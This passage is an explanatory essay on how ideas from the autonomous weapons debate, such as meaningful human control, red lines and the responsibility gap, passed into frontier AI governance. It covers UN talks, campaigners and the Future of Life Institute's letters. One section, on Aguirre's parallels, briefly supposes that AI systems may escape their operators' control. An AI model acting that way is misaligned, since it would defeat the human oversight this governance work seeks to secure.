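# How concepts from the autonomous weapons debate moved into frontier AI governance

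## The campaign against autonomous weapons and the UN talks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Academics and campaigners have argued since about 2009 over whether international law should forbid such weapons, and governments have discussed the question in Geneva since 2014, under a UN treaty on conventional arms. This was the first sustained attempt to write international rules for machines that act without a human decision. When governments and companies later began to write rules for general-purpose AI, mostly after 2022, they used some of the same terms, such as human control, the human in the loop and the red line. Some of that vocabulary came from the weapons debate, but some came from other sources, so the debate's influence is easy to overstate.

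### What an autonomous weapon is

An armed drone is remote-controlled if a pilot watches its video feed and decides when to fire, however advanced its electronics. An autonomous drone selects its own target. Soldiers might launch one towards a stretch of road with a general instruction to destroy tanks, and its software would compare the camera image with stored patterns and steer it into the first match. The soldiers would have chosen the road and the kind of target, but not the particular tank, and at launch they would not have known whether one would come along. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, warns that users of such weapons will probably not know whom or what they will hit, or when and where. According to activists cited in the Associated Press'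 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), drones that can strike on their own have already been used in conflict zones, though not yet widely.

The definition doesn't require AI. A heat sensor and a simple rule could select targets, and Human Rights Watch, in *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024), accordingly defined these weapons by their reliance on sensor processing rather than human input. AI matters because it widens the range of things a machine can pick out and makes the machine's choices harder to predict.

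Governments did not agree on their own description of an autonomous weapon until September 2026. They described it as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with fatal results, without an operator intervening. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks read out an understanding that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers a weapon if officers name only a class of targets and leave the system to find them, but not if they pick out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it. The tank-hunting drone is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though people set its parameters.

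It remains unclear which components count as part of an autonomous weapon. Earlier drafts, including the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated" combination. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari explained that this wording excluded, for example, a weather station that might send data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. The newer phrase, "operating together", is looser. Sari argued that in a network where any sensor may feed any launcher, nobody can say in advance which pieces make up the weapon. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. Sari's argument is stronger, at least for networked forces, where the set of components may differ from one strike to the next.

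Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, and a single model may draft a contract, write software or sort satellite photographs. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. Asked to fix a fault in a program, it searches the code, edits files, runs the tests and tries again, often without a person approving each step. An agent resembles the drone in that somebody sets a goal and the machine works out the details. But an army sends the drone out to do one job, whereas nobody can list beforehand everything an agent might do. The people in charge also differ. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, stressed that private firms decide which frontier models to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards.

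### From a small committee to Geneva

Chesterman dates the first efforts at global rules to around 2009, when a few academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In *Wired for War*, published that year, the political scientist P. W. Singer described how quickly armed forces were adopting robots. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, also published in 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed software that would make weapons obey the laws of war, and thought such weapons might one day obey them better than frightened soldiers do. Russia's delegation was still arguing at the Geneva talks in 2026 that autonomous weapons had large humanitarian advantages.

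Human Rights Watch brought autonomous weapons to wider public attention in November 2012 with a report calling for a ban before they came into use. *Losing Humanity* argued that such weapons could not distinguish civilians from soldiers well enough to comply with the law, and that there might be nobody to hold responsible when one killed unlawfully. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. A few weeks later Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a milder measure, a moratorium under which states would neither produce nor use the weapons until they had agreed on a framework for them.

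That appeal helped to put the subject before the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who first discussed it in 2014. The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980 to which its parties attach separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon. The fourth protocol banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely, and the ICRC still cites it as proof that early action works. The forum was attractive because its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, all of which have stayed out of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions.

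The drawback of that membership is the consensus rule, under which a decision fails if any one party objects. Since 2017 the parties have worked through a Group of Governmental Experts, which needs consensus to adopt a report, and the parties then need consensus again to decide what the group should do next. The mandate they gave the group in 2023, reproduced in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was therefore worded carefully. The group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument might be a treaty or only a declaration, so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that did not could both accept the phrase.

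Despite its name, the expert group is open to every party, and diplomats do much of the talking. The ICRC, academics and campaigners contribute as observers. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. He drew up a "rolling text" from the states' proposals and revised it as they argued. The group had 30 days of formal meetings over those three years to work on the text.

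Stop Killer Robots, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), pointed to Article 8 of the convention, which offers a formal way around the veto. A state proposes a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, which means 65 or more, a negotiating conference follows that any state in the world may join. By the campaign's count, 66 parties had already declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Those 66 may not all support using Article 8, because a government might be willing to negotiate alongside Russia and the United States but not over their objections.

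### Prohibiting some weapons and restricting the rest

The early campaign wanted a pre-emptive ban, adopted before the technology was in wide use. The proposal with the broadest support today is a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of others. The ICRC's version would prohibit unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people directly. It would limit the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. The tank-hunting drone could stay in service, perhaps for an hour at a time over ground without civilians, but it would be illegal if its software targeted people.

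António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, endorsed this scheme in October 2023. In a joint appeal, reported in UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, they asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. They also called weapons controlled by machine learning unacceptably dangerous, describing machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". Taken literally, their objection would rule out a drone that learned from examples what a tank looks like. People now have a similar worry about frontier models, whose behavior their own developers cannot fully predict.

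A weaker version of this two-tier scheme was already acceptable to everyone. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the expert group's 2023 report held that states must not deploy systems that cannot comply with international law, and that they should limit the targets, duration and scope of operations. A ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully forbids nothing that the law permits today, whereas the ICRC's ban on weapons aimed at people would forbid some things that are now legal. Much of the dispute in Geneva is about which of these two bans governments mean when they say they support prohibitions.

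### Who wanted a treaty and who resisted

Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. Austria has led them at the UN in New York, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations in 2026. Support for negotiations grew quickly towards the end of the talks. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 countries with that view.

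The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records the objections. Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restriction, saying that existing humanitarian law applies in full and that each state should decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control. India did not want rules that would hinder legitimate research or stigmatise a technology. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, but did not explicitly reject a treaty. Singapore made the most thoughtful case for delay, arguing that a treaty without the states that build and operate these weapons would hardly be effective. That is a fair point about a treaty's direct effect, but it leaves aside the possibility that a ban may put pressure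 on states outside it, as supporters of the landmine treaty have always claimed.

The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes give a better picture of opinion than the CCW can. Its resolutions are not binding.

| Vote in the General Assembly | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
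| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The first resolution did little beyond noting "serious challenges and concerns". The second set up informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The third did not renew those consultations and urged the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called this result extremely disappointing.

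Chesterman remarks that willingness to accept even non-binding commitments has tended to "vary inversely with capacity to deploy such systems". The General Assembly votes only partly fit this pattern. The United States voted yes in 2023 (Jiji Press, *国連、「AI兵器」で初の総会決議 議論加速へ、152カ国賛成*, 2023) and no in 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025), after a change of administration but not much change in American capacity. India moved the other way, from a no in 2023 to an abstention in 2024, and in 2025 it was among neither the opponents nor the abstainers. China abstained each time. The 15 countries that abstained in 2024 included Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). Nearness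 to Russia explains those six abstentions better than the size of the countries' arms industries does.

### The consensus report of 4 September 2026

In den Bosch got a report adopted on the last day of the last session, Friday 4 September, after stopping the clock in the afternoon and calling the delegates back for the evening. The non-binding report describes the weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies to them, requires "control and human judgment" in their use (a phrase derived from the campaign's "meaningful human control"), and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. It recommended that the review conference in November endorse these elements and decide what the group should do next. The conference settled for two more years of talks.

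States dropped a good deal of text to reach consensus. At the preparatory meeting a few days later, Austria complained, according to the United Nations transcript, that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Brazil said the text had lost reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version. Cuba regretted the loss of the ethical considerations, and Mexico wanted firmer provisions on bias. Most of these terms are also common in civilian AI policy. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires makers of high-risk systems to build in event logs so that the system's actions can be traced afterwards, a stricter rule on traceability than anything the states could agree on for weapons.

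Delegates interpreted the report differently. France and Spain said that it confirmed the two-tier approach, while Cuba regretted that the approach was missing. Both readings seem possible because, according to Brazil, the drafters had diluted the once clear language on prohibitions. The United Nations record of the final day shows that Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard, that they did not call for constant human control, and that the group's work should never become the basis of a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), found that the text fell short of the progress states had made but was enough to begin negotiating. Still, agreeing on a description of the weapons after a decade of trying was significant in a forum where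 one objection can block a decision, and even the American delegation said so with some warmth.

### Telling a borrowed idea from an independent one

A similarity between a rule for weapons and a rule for AI models is weak evidence that the second came from the first. Chesterman says largely separate expert communities work on military AI, everyday civilian AI and advanced AI, and dates serious policy attention to advanced models to about 2022. The weapons debate began more than ten years earlier, so borrowing was possible. But if the communities seldom talked to each other, a claim of borrowing would need evidence of how the ideas passed between them.

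The best evidence that an AI policy borrowed a phrase from the weapons debate is an acknowledgement by its drafters, in a footnote or a speech. A shared phrase alone is weak evidence, because language also moves from civilian AI policy into the weapons debate. For example, according to the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a peace organisation and a German political foundation held a side event on human control during the expert group's final session. They compared the EU's and South Korea's civilian AI laws and considered the implications for the weapons talks.

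Some people worked on both autonomous weapons and frontier AI. Max Tegmark, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, is a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for its warnings about advanced AI. Tegmark was also involved in the debate around the Geneva weapons talks, and in November 2026 the Associated Press quoted him deploring a fourteenth year of mere talk. Such overlap shows how an idea could have moved between the two fields, but not in which direction. Someone who feared powerful AI before joining the weapons campaign may have brought that fear into it.

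An author may also draw an explicit analogy, arguing that AI models need a certain rule because weapons need it, or that AI negotiators should avoid what went wrong in the CCW. Such an analogy is good evidence of what the author had in mind but weaker evidence of influence, since people often reach a conclusion first and find the analogy afterwards.

But the same ideas also have older sources, most obviously nuclear arms control. People who propose an international inspectorate for AI usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model, and they would have done so without the campaign against killer robots. Nuclear policy also has its own tradition of insisting on a human decision. In December 2025, according to the United Nations, the General Assembly held a separate vote demanding human control over nuclear command systems that include AI, which passed by 118 votes to 9 with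 44 abstentions. Safety engineers were fitting machines with emergency stops and interlocks, and speaking of the operator in the control loop, long before 2009.

Another body of literature concerns superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known modern account of the worry about controlling such machines. Chesterman cites Bostrom when calling for red lines against uncontrollable AI.

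The campaign against autonomous weapons took the idea of banning a weapon in advance from the protocol on blinding lasers, and much of its method from the campaign against landmines. An AI rule that resembles an autonomous weapons rule may therefore come from a shared earlier source rather than from the weapons debate. That is the safer guess when nobody acknowledged borrowing, worked on both issues or drew the comparison.

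## The people and organisations that worked on both issues

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, has campaigned on both autonomous weapons and frontier AI. It helped organise a scientists' letter against the weapons in 2015 and a pledge in 2018, then published a call to pause AI training in 2023 and a statement against superintelligence in 2025. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio signed all four. The humanitarian organisations that built the campaign against killer robots mostly stayed with weapons, so only a small group of people was in a position to bring ideas from one field to the other.

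### From the weapons letter to the pause letter

FLI was founded in 2014, and its leaders worried about superintelligence before they campaigned on weapons. That spring Max Tegmark, one of the founders, wrote a newspaper article with Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, warning that people might lose control of machines cleverer than themselves. They mentioned autonomous weapons as a nearer problem and noted that the UN and Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty on them. Russell and Tegmark may have learned from the weapons debate later, but their fear of powerful AI did not come from it.

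Russell had the idea for the 2015 letter, according to the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2015). Tegmark reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, announced it that July at a conference in Buenos Aires, and that FLI had helped to organise the letter. The signatories warned of an arms race and asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Campaigners had been using the phrase "meaningful human control" since 2013, so in this case at least the AI researchers took a term from the humanitarian side.

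The two sides were on good terms. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) welcomed the letter, and Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* lists Stephen Goose, then director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, among the signatories. People whose main concern was human extinction also signed, including Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, two founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). By the time Ecohustler, an environmental magazine, reprinted the letter, 3,462 AI and robotics researchers and 18,909 other people had signed it.

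In 2015 the signatories had asked governments to act, but in 2018 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked researchers and companies to restrain themselves by signing its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. When Tegmark announced the pledge in Stockholm that July, more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it (Future of Life Institute, 2018). Google DeepMind signed as a company, and its co-founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed as individuals.

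A laboratory that sold no weapons gave up little by signing the pledge, which included no way to check whether anyone kept it. Bengio still expected stigma to work and, according to Common Dreams (2018), argued that public shaming had worked against landmines. Supporters of the landmine treaty had long made the same argument, and Bengio is a documented case of an AI researcher taking it up.

FLI published another open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatories, but no leading laboratory paused.

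FLI carried over a way of campaigning from the autonomous weapons debate more than an argument. The text of the pause letter owes very little to the weapons campaign and does not mention weapons. FLI's examples of technologies that society had already halted were human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. Anyone working from the weapons debate would surely have included blinding lasers. The references include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and books by Russell and Tegmark about advanced AI. Some of the wording resembles that of 2018, but the signatories then were objecting to delegating the decision to kill to a machine, while those in 2023 objected to delegating decisions about civilisation to "unelected tech leaders".

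In 2026 FLI was still working on both issues, but addressed a different audience on each. In February it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules in the United States, at state and federal level. In September it held a forum on autonomous weapons in New York with six governments, the UN Human Rights Office, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. According to FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin in November* (2026), the speakers wanted the CCW's review conference to open treaty negotiations. FLI has a separate head of military AI governance, Anna Hehir.

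### Who signed what

Readers can gauge how far the supporters overlap from two appeals made in the autumn of 2025. FLI's statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and Hardin (2026) named its best-known supporters in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

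The table includes a signature only if the name appears on a published list or in the organisers' announcement. A dash does not prove that somebody refused to sign, since some of the full lists contain tens of thousands of names and a signature may have been missed.

| Signatory | Weapons letter, 2015 | Weapons pledge, 2018 | Pause letter, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Global Call, 2025 |
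|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Max Tegmark | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Elon Musk | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Jaan Tallinn | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| Steve Wozniak | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Demis Hassabis | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Beatrice Fihn | – | – | – | yes | – |
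| Robert Trager | – | – | – | – | yes |

Tegmark promoted the superintelligence statement as FLI's president, so the dash in that column does not mean he opposed it. Only Russell and Bengio have a signature in every column. Russell was publicly worried about both issues by 2014, whereas Bengio opposed the weapons first. In 2017, Bengio and Hinton joined other company founders in a further letter on autonomous weapons, and Bengio told the Future of Life Institute (2017) that using AI in such weapons "hurts my sense of ethics". He began to warn prominently about losing control of AI only in 2023. He is the best example of a person who moved from weapons to frontier AI, but he attributes his change of mind to the sudden progress of language models.

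Russell wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, but he described the superintelligence statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

Signing against autonomous weapons did not commit anyone to a view about superintelligence. Hassabis signed twice while running a company that was trying to build general-purpose AI. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, signed the 2015 letter and later became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity.

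Nuclear and chemical arms control had their own links to frontier AI. Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in a treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Future of Life Institute organised a scientists' letter for that treaty, with 3,789 signatures, long before the dispute over frontier AI. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, signed the Global Call, and Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on nuclear policy in the White House, signed the superintelligence statement. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations, as Clarke reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026).

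Trager is a political scientist who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In 2022 he argued in the magazine *Foreign Policy* for regulating autonomous weapons, and a year later he led a proposal for governing civilian AI internationally. Although he had worked on both issues, he and his co-authors modelled the proposal on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering.

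The most direct link between the lists is the phrase "meaningful human control". The 2015 letter used it, and the organisers of the Global Call warned that it would become harder "to exert meaningful human control" over AI. Russell, Bengio, Tegmark and Hinton signed both texts, so they knew the phrase, but other people organised the Global Call, and it is unclear whether any of the four suggested it.

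### Weapons as a dry run for AGI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, gave the fullest explanation of why one organisation should work on both issues. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (November 2020), he addressed effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of them feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. He wrote because FLI had the strong impression that some of them did not think autonomous weapons were important.

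Aguirre called the governance of autonomous weapons a "dry-run, and precedent" for the governance of AGI. He argued that rival powers would one day have to agree on limits to AGI, and that the necessary methods and institutions would have to be developed first. Civilian bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, leave out military questions to reach agreement more easily, so they get no practice with the disputes over national power that would matter most in a race to AGI. Autonomous weapons offered that practice, and Aguirre thought they were the easiest available "win" in coordination among military powers. Most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them, and few companies yet made money from the kinds that a treaty might prohibit.

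Aguirre listed seven parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. In both fields, rivals are tempted to race, and racing makes them careless about safety. Armed forces and national governments are inevitably involved in developing autonomous weapons, and he thought that armed forces might also become involved in AGI and that governments probably would. Developers in both fields tend to be secretive, partly because some of what they know would be dangerous to publish. Both technologies raise the question of who is responsible for a machine's decisions, although weapons raise it more plainly. Both may behave unpredictably, and both may escape their operators' control. Finally, early versions are dangerous because they make mistakes, while later versions are dangerous because they are competent. An early drone might mistake a school bus for an armoured vehicle, whereas a later one might reliably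 kill the people its owner chose.

Aguirre expected unpredictability to get worse as AI improved, at least for weapons that fight other weapons. Officers want to know what their own weapons will do, but an enemy who also knows can exploit them. He wondered whether anyone could build a system that was predictable to its owner but not to an adversary, and suggested that the answer would matter in any world with several competing AI systems. One commenter argued that engineers make software secure by understanding everything it does, and that if the developers of an AGI ever find themselves fighting it, they have already lost. That seems right for one developer and one model, but Aguirre's question is harder to dismiss if many companies' agents bargain and compete with each other.

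### The replies, six years later

Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who helped run one of the online forums where the post appeared, were not persuaded. Pace gave a probability of at least 30 percent that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come out of science, engineering or profitable services, in which case treaties about warfare did not seem an obvious tool for dealing with it. Aguirre agreed that the weapons work would then set less of a precedent and that work at places like the OECD would matter more. But nobody knew where AGI would come from, and he thought it sensible to plan for several possibilities.

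Pace was right about this and, if anything, too cautious. Private companies have built the leading frontier models and sell them to the public. Aguirre was right that armed forces would want them too. According to the *Global Call*, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. A treaty on autonomous weapons might have settled part of that dispute, but it would not have affected how Anthropic trains its models.

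Pace also doubted that a human in the loop would achieve much, because a man in an office who presses "confirm" every time, without understanding the trade-offs the system is making, hardly changes anything. Aguirre did not answer this directly. He said that drawing lines is difficult, but that experts gathered in a room had come up with many good ideas. The campaigners had seen the problem Pace described, which is why they asked for human control to be "meaningful". The expert group's 2026 report dropped that word, so the man in Pace's example might well satisfy its wording.

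The sharpest disagreement was about trust. Pace feared that a pointless and costly rule for military AI would turn AI companies against regulators in general. Habryka thought most regulation did more harm than good, and complained that FLI relied on viral films and strong rhetoric without working out where a rule should stop. He pointed out that the same people would later ask for rules on AGI, so a badly judged campaign on weapons would damage their credibility when it mattered more. Aguirre thought that agreements tend to make further agreements easier, and that armies would have some policy on autonomous weapons even without a treaty. He also thought the fair comparison was with arms control successes such as the Biological Weapons Convention rather than with business regulation.

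FLI does not seem to have lost much trust so far, since six governments and the ICRC shared a platform with it in 2026. Nor have the laboratories united in opposition. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed the Global Call, whose organisers give autonomous weapons as an example of a possible red line. But Pace worried about the effects of a bad law, and states have not adopted any law on autonomous weapons. Without one, Aguirre's virtuous cycle has had no success to start from.

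Another critic, commenting under the post, argued that if people eventually want a safe AGI rather than none, armies should practise making autonomous systems reliable, and a ban would prevent that. The critic also doubted that the landmine treaty had taught anyone much about AGI, and thought it would be easier to reach agreement on civilian AI or supercomputing. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon, so armies could still get plenty of practice with defensive and non-lethal systems. He thought agreement on civilian subjects would prove little because the stakes for armed forces were too low.

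Both were partly right. Civilian rules did turn out to be easier to agree on. The EU has since passed its AI Act, and the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, while the weapons talks have produced nothing binding. But governments managed this largely by leaving defence out, as Aguirre had described, so they still have little practice in limiting AI that their own armed forces want.

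Aguirre weakened his own case when he told Habryka that limits on AI developers were "a relatively distinct" issue from arms control. A little over two years later, FLI was asking governments to impose such limits. If the issues are distinct, diplomats may learn from years of talks in Geneva how to negotiate with rivals over AI, but not how to supervise a company that trains models.

### The campaigners who stayed with weapons

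Human Rights Watch, Article 36 (a small British organisation that works on weapons law) and Stop Killer Robots are not among the organisations behind the Global Call. Their cooperation with FLI has been about weapons. Goose signed the 2015 letter, and Article 36 signed the 2018 pledge. An organisation may decline to sign something simply because it lies outside its work, so their absence is not evidence of hostility. But their case against autonomous weapons never depended on the risk of extinction, and a reader could accept everything in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* without believing that superintelligence is possible.

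Peace Movement Aotearoa, from New Zealand, is an exception. It was one of seven organisations that agreed in New York in November 2012 to form the killer robots coalition. It later signed both FLI's weapons pledge and the Global Call.

Research on earlier campaigns helps explain why there are not more exceptions. In *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) studied six disarmament campaigns, from landmines to killer robots. They mapped the links between the organisations' websites, interviewed campaigners and followed their careers, and found the same few people working on one campaign after another. Mary Wareham, for example, helped coordinate the landmine campaign, worked on cluster munitions and small arms for Oxfam in New Zealand, and then coordinated the killer robots campaign at Human Rights Watch. These campaigners know one another, the diplomatic procedures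 and a style of argument based on civilian suffering. When a campaign winds down, they look for another weapon they can use that knowledge against.

The nuclear campaign that Fihn led is the best example. It began in 2007 with traditional peace slogans, and Fihn told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the early campaign had been "much more focused on the traditional model of nuclear issues". After the treaty on cluster munitions came into force in 2010, campaigners who had worked on cluster munitions joined the nuclear campaign, and by 2012 they had seats on a new steering committee. They collected survivors' testimony and medical evidence, as they had done for cluster bombs, and the campaign began to present nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem.

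The academics who first raised the issue of killer robots wanted regulation. In 2008 Richard Moyes, a veteran of the cluster munitions campaign, found little support for a campaign at the organisation where he worked. He and a colleague founded Article 36 in 2011, and in March 2012 it became the first non-governmental organisation to call publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch had been circulating a memo on the subject without much urgency, but acted soon afterwards. Seven of the eight organisations on the campaign's first steering committee had worked on landmines or had leaders who did, and they chose to demand a ban, as they had before. Wareham explained the choice by telling researchers "We don't do arms control" and describing Human Rights Watch's work as humanitarian disarmament.

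The political scientist Charli Carpenter gives more weight to large organisations. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, she wrote that other groups had ignored the academics for years, until Human Rights Watch published its report in 2012. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined a steering committee. The dates are consistent with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's account of who moved first, but the rush after the report suggests that Human Rights Watch's backing still mattered a great deal. On either account, the disarmament organisations would have taken up frontier AI only if Human Rights Watch had led them to it or if their experienced staff had seen a use for their skills.

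Neither has happened on a significant scale. The lead organisers of the Global Call came from AI policy and AI safety groups. A campaigner who has spent twenty years on the laws of war and the effects of explosives on civilians has no obvious advantage in arguing about how a company should test a language model. Funding is also short. Wareham said in 2017 that funding for the killer robots campaign was falling, while the same organisations were also campaigning on nuclear and explosive weapons.

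Another, simpler reason may be that campaigners against autonomous weapons are still busy with that campaign, which has at least two more years of talks to attend. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, campaigners take up new issues mainly when an old campaign ends and frees their time.

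## Meaningful human control as a standard for AI in general

The campaigners mostly kept their focus on weapons, but their best-known phrase, "meaningful human control", spread much further. Engineers now apply it to self-driving cars and hiring software, and people who worry about superintelligence apply it to frontier models. The spread from weapons to civilian AI is well documented, but it is much less certain whether the phrase also influenced the statements that governments and companies made about frontier AI in 2026.

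### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which was about learning machines in general. He started from a common view in ethics and law that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose differently. This view is easy to apply to an ordinary machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do and is responsible if it does something else, and the operator is responsible for misusing it.

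When a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, the manufacturer cannot predict how its behaviour will change. If it uses a neural network, the operator cannot check what it has learned, because the network stores this as numbers that nobody can read as rules. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so a harmful mistake need not be a defect. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator then has the control that responsibility requires. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody would be responsible for some of the harm they did.

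Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and he asked who could answer for the deaths. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong people, and in any case they could neither foresee nor control its choices. The commanding officer ordered the mission but not the bombing, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less the officer's orders determine what it hits. Blaming the aircraft would mean punishing it, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. Sparrow held that it is wrong to fight in a way that leaves nobody to answer for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

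The main reply is that people still control the decision to use the machine. An officer who knows that a drone sometimes picks the wrong target, and launches it anyway, has chosen to impose that risk on others. Sparrow had considered this and thought it unfair to blame officers for choices that were not theirs. But Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argued that he should have asked whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. They thought public authorities could regulate this as they do for other engineered products, by limiting how often the weapon may fail. If the limit is fair and the weapon stays within it, a particular wrongful death may be nobody's fault, as with some accidents.

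This reply is convincing for machines whose failure rate people can measure. An army can show a drone thousands of pictures of tanks and buses and count the mistakes. The reply is less convincing for a language-model agent, because nobody can list the situations the agent will face, so nobody can tell its users how much risk they are accepting. Matthias's argument therefore fits frontier AI rather well, even when a model stops learning before it goes on sale.

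### Article 36's phrase and the American alternative

A rule can require in advance that somebody has enough control to be responsible, rather than leaving people to decide whom to blame afterwards. Article 36 proposed such a rule in an April 2013 paper on British policy. British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 wanted to know what that control would consist of. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to the Article 36 paper and report that it was already a central theme when the CCW first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014.

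The word "attacks" was important because commanders have to apply the laws of war to each attack, checking that the target is military and that the harm to civilians is not excessive. If an attack could last for weeks and extend across a whole province, a single decision to launch would authorize thousands of strikes.

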